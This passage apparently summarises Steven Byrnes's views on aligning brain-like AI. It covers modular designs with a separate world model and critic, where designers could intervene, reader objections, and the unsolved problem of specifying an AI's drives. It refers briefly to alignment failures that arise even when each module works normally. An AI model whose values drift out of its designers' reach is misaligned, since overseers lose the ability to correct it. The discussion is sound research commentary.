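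According to Byrnes, one advantage of designs with separate modules is that designers know where the world model and the critic are stored and how each one learns, even if they can't read either. They therefore know where they could intervene, though not what to change. Another reader doubted that the division would hold, because planning and values might end up in the part labelled "world model". Byrnes replied that the failures he had described arise even when each module does its normal job.

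By 2023 Byrnes had worked full time for years on the missing drives, but in 2026 they are still a research problem, and engineers have no design they could build. Even copying human drives might not be enough. When a reader asked why people don't have an alignment problem, Byrnes answered that he wasn't sure what people would do if they became much more intelligent and could invent every possible technology.
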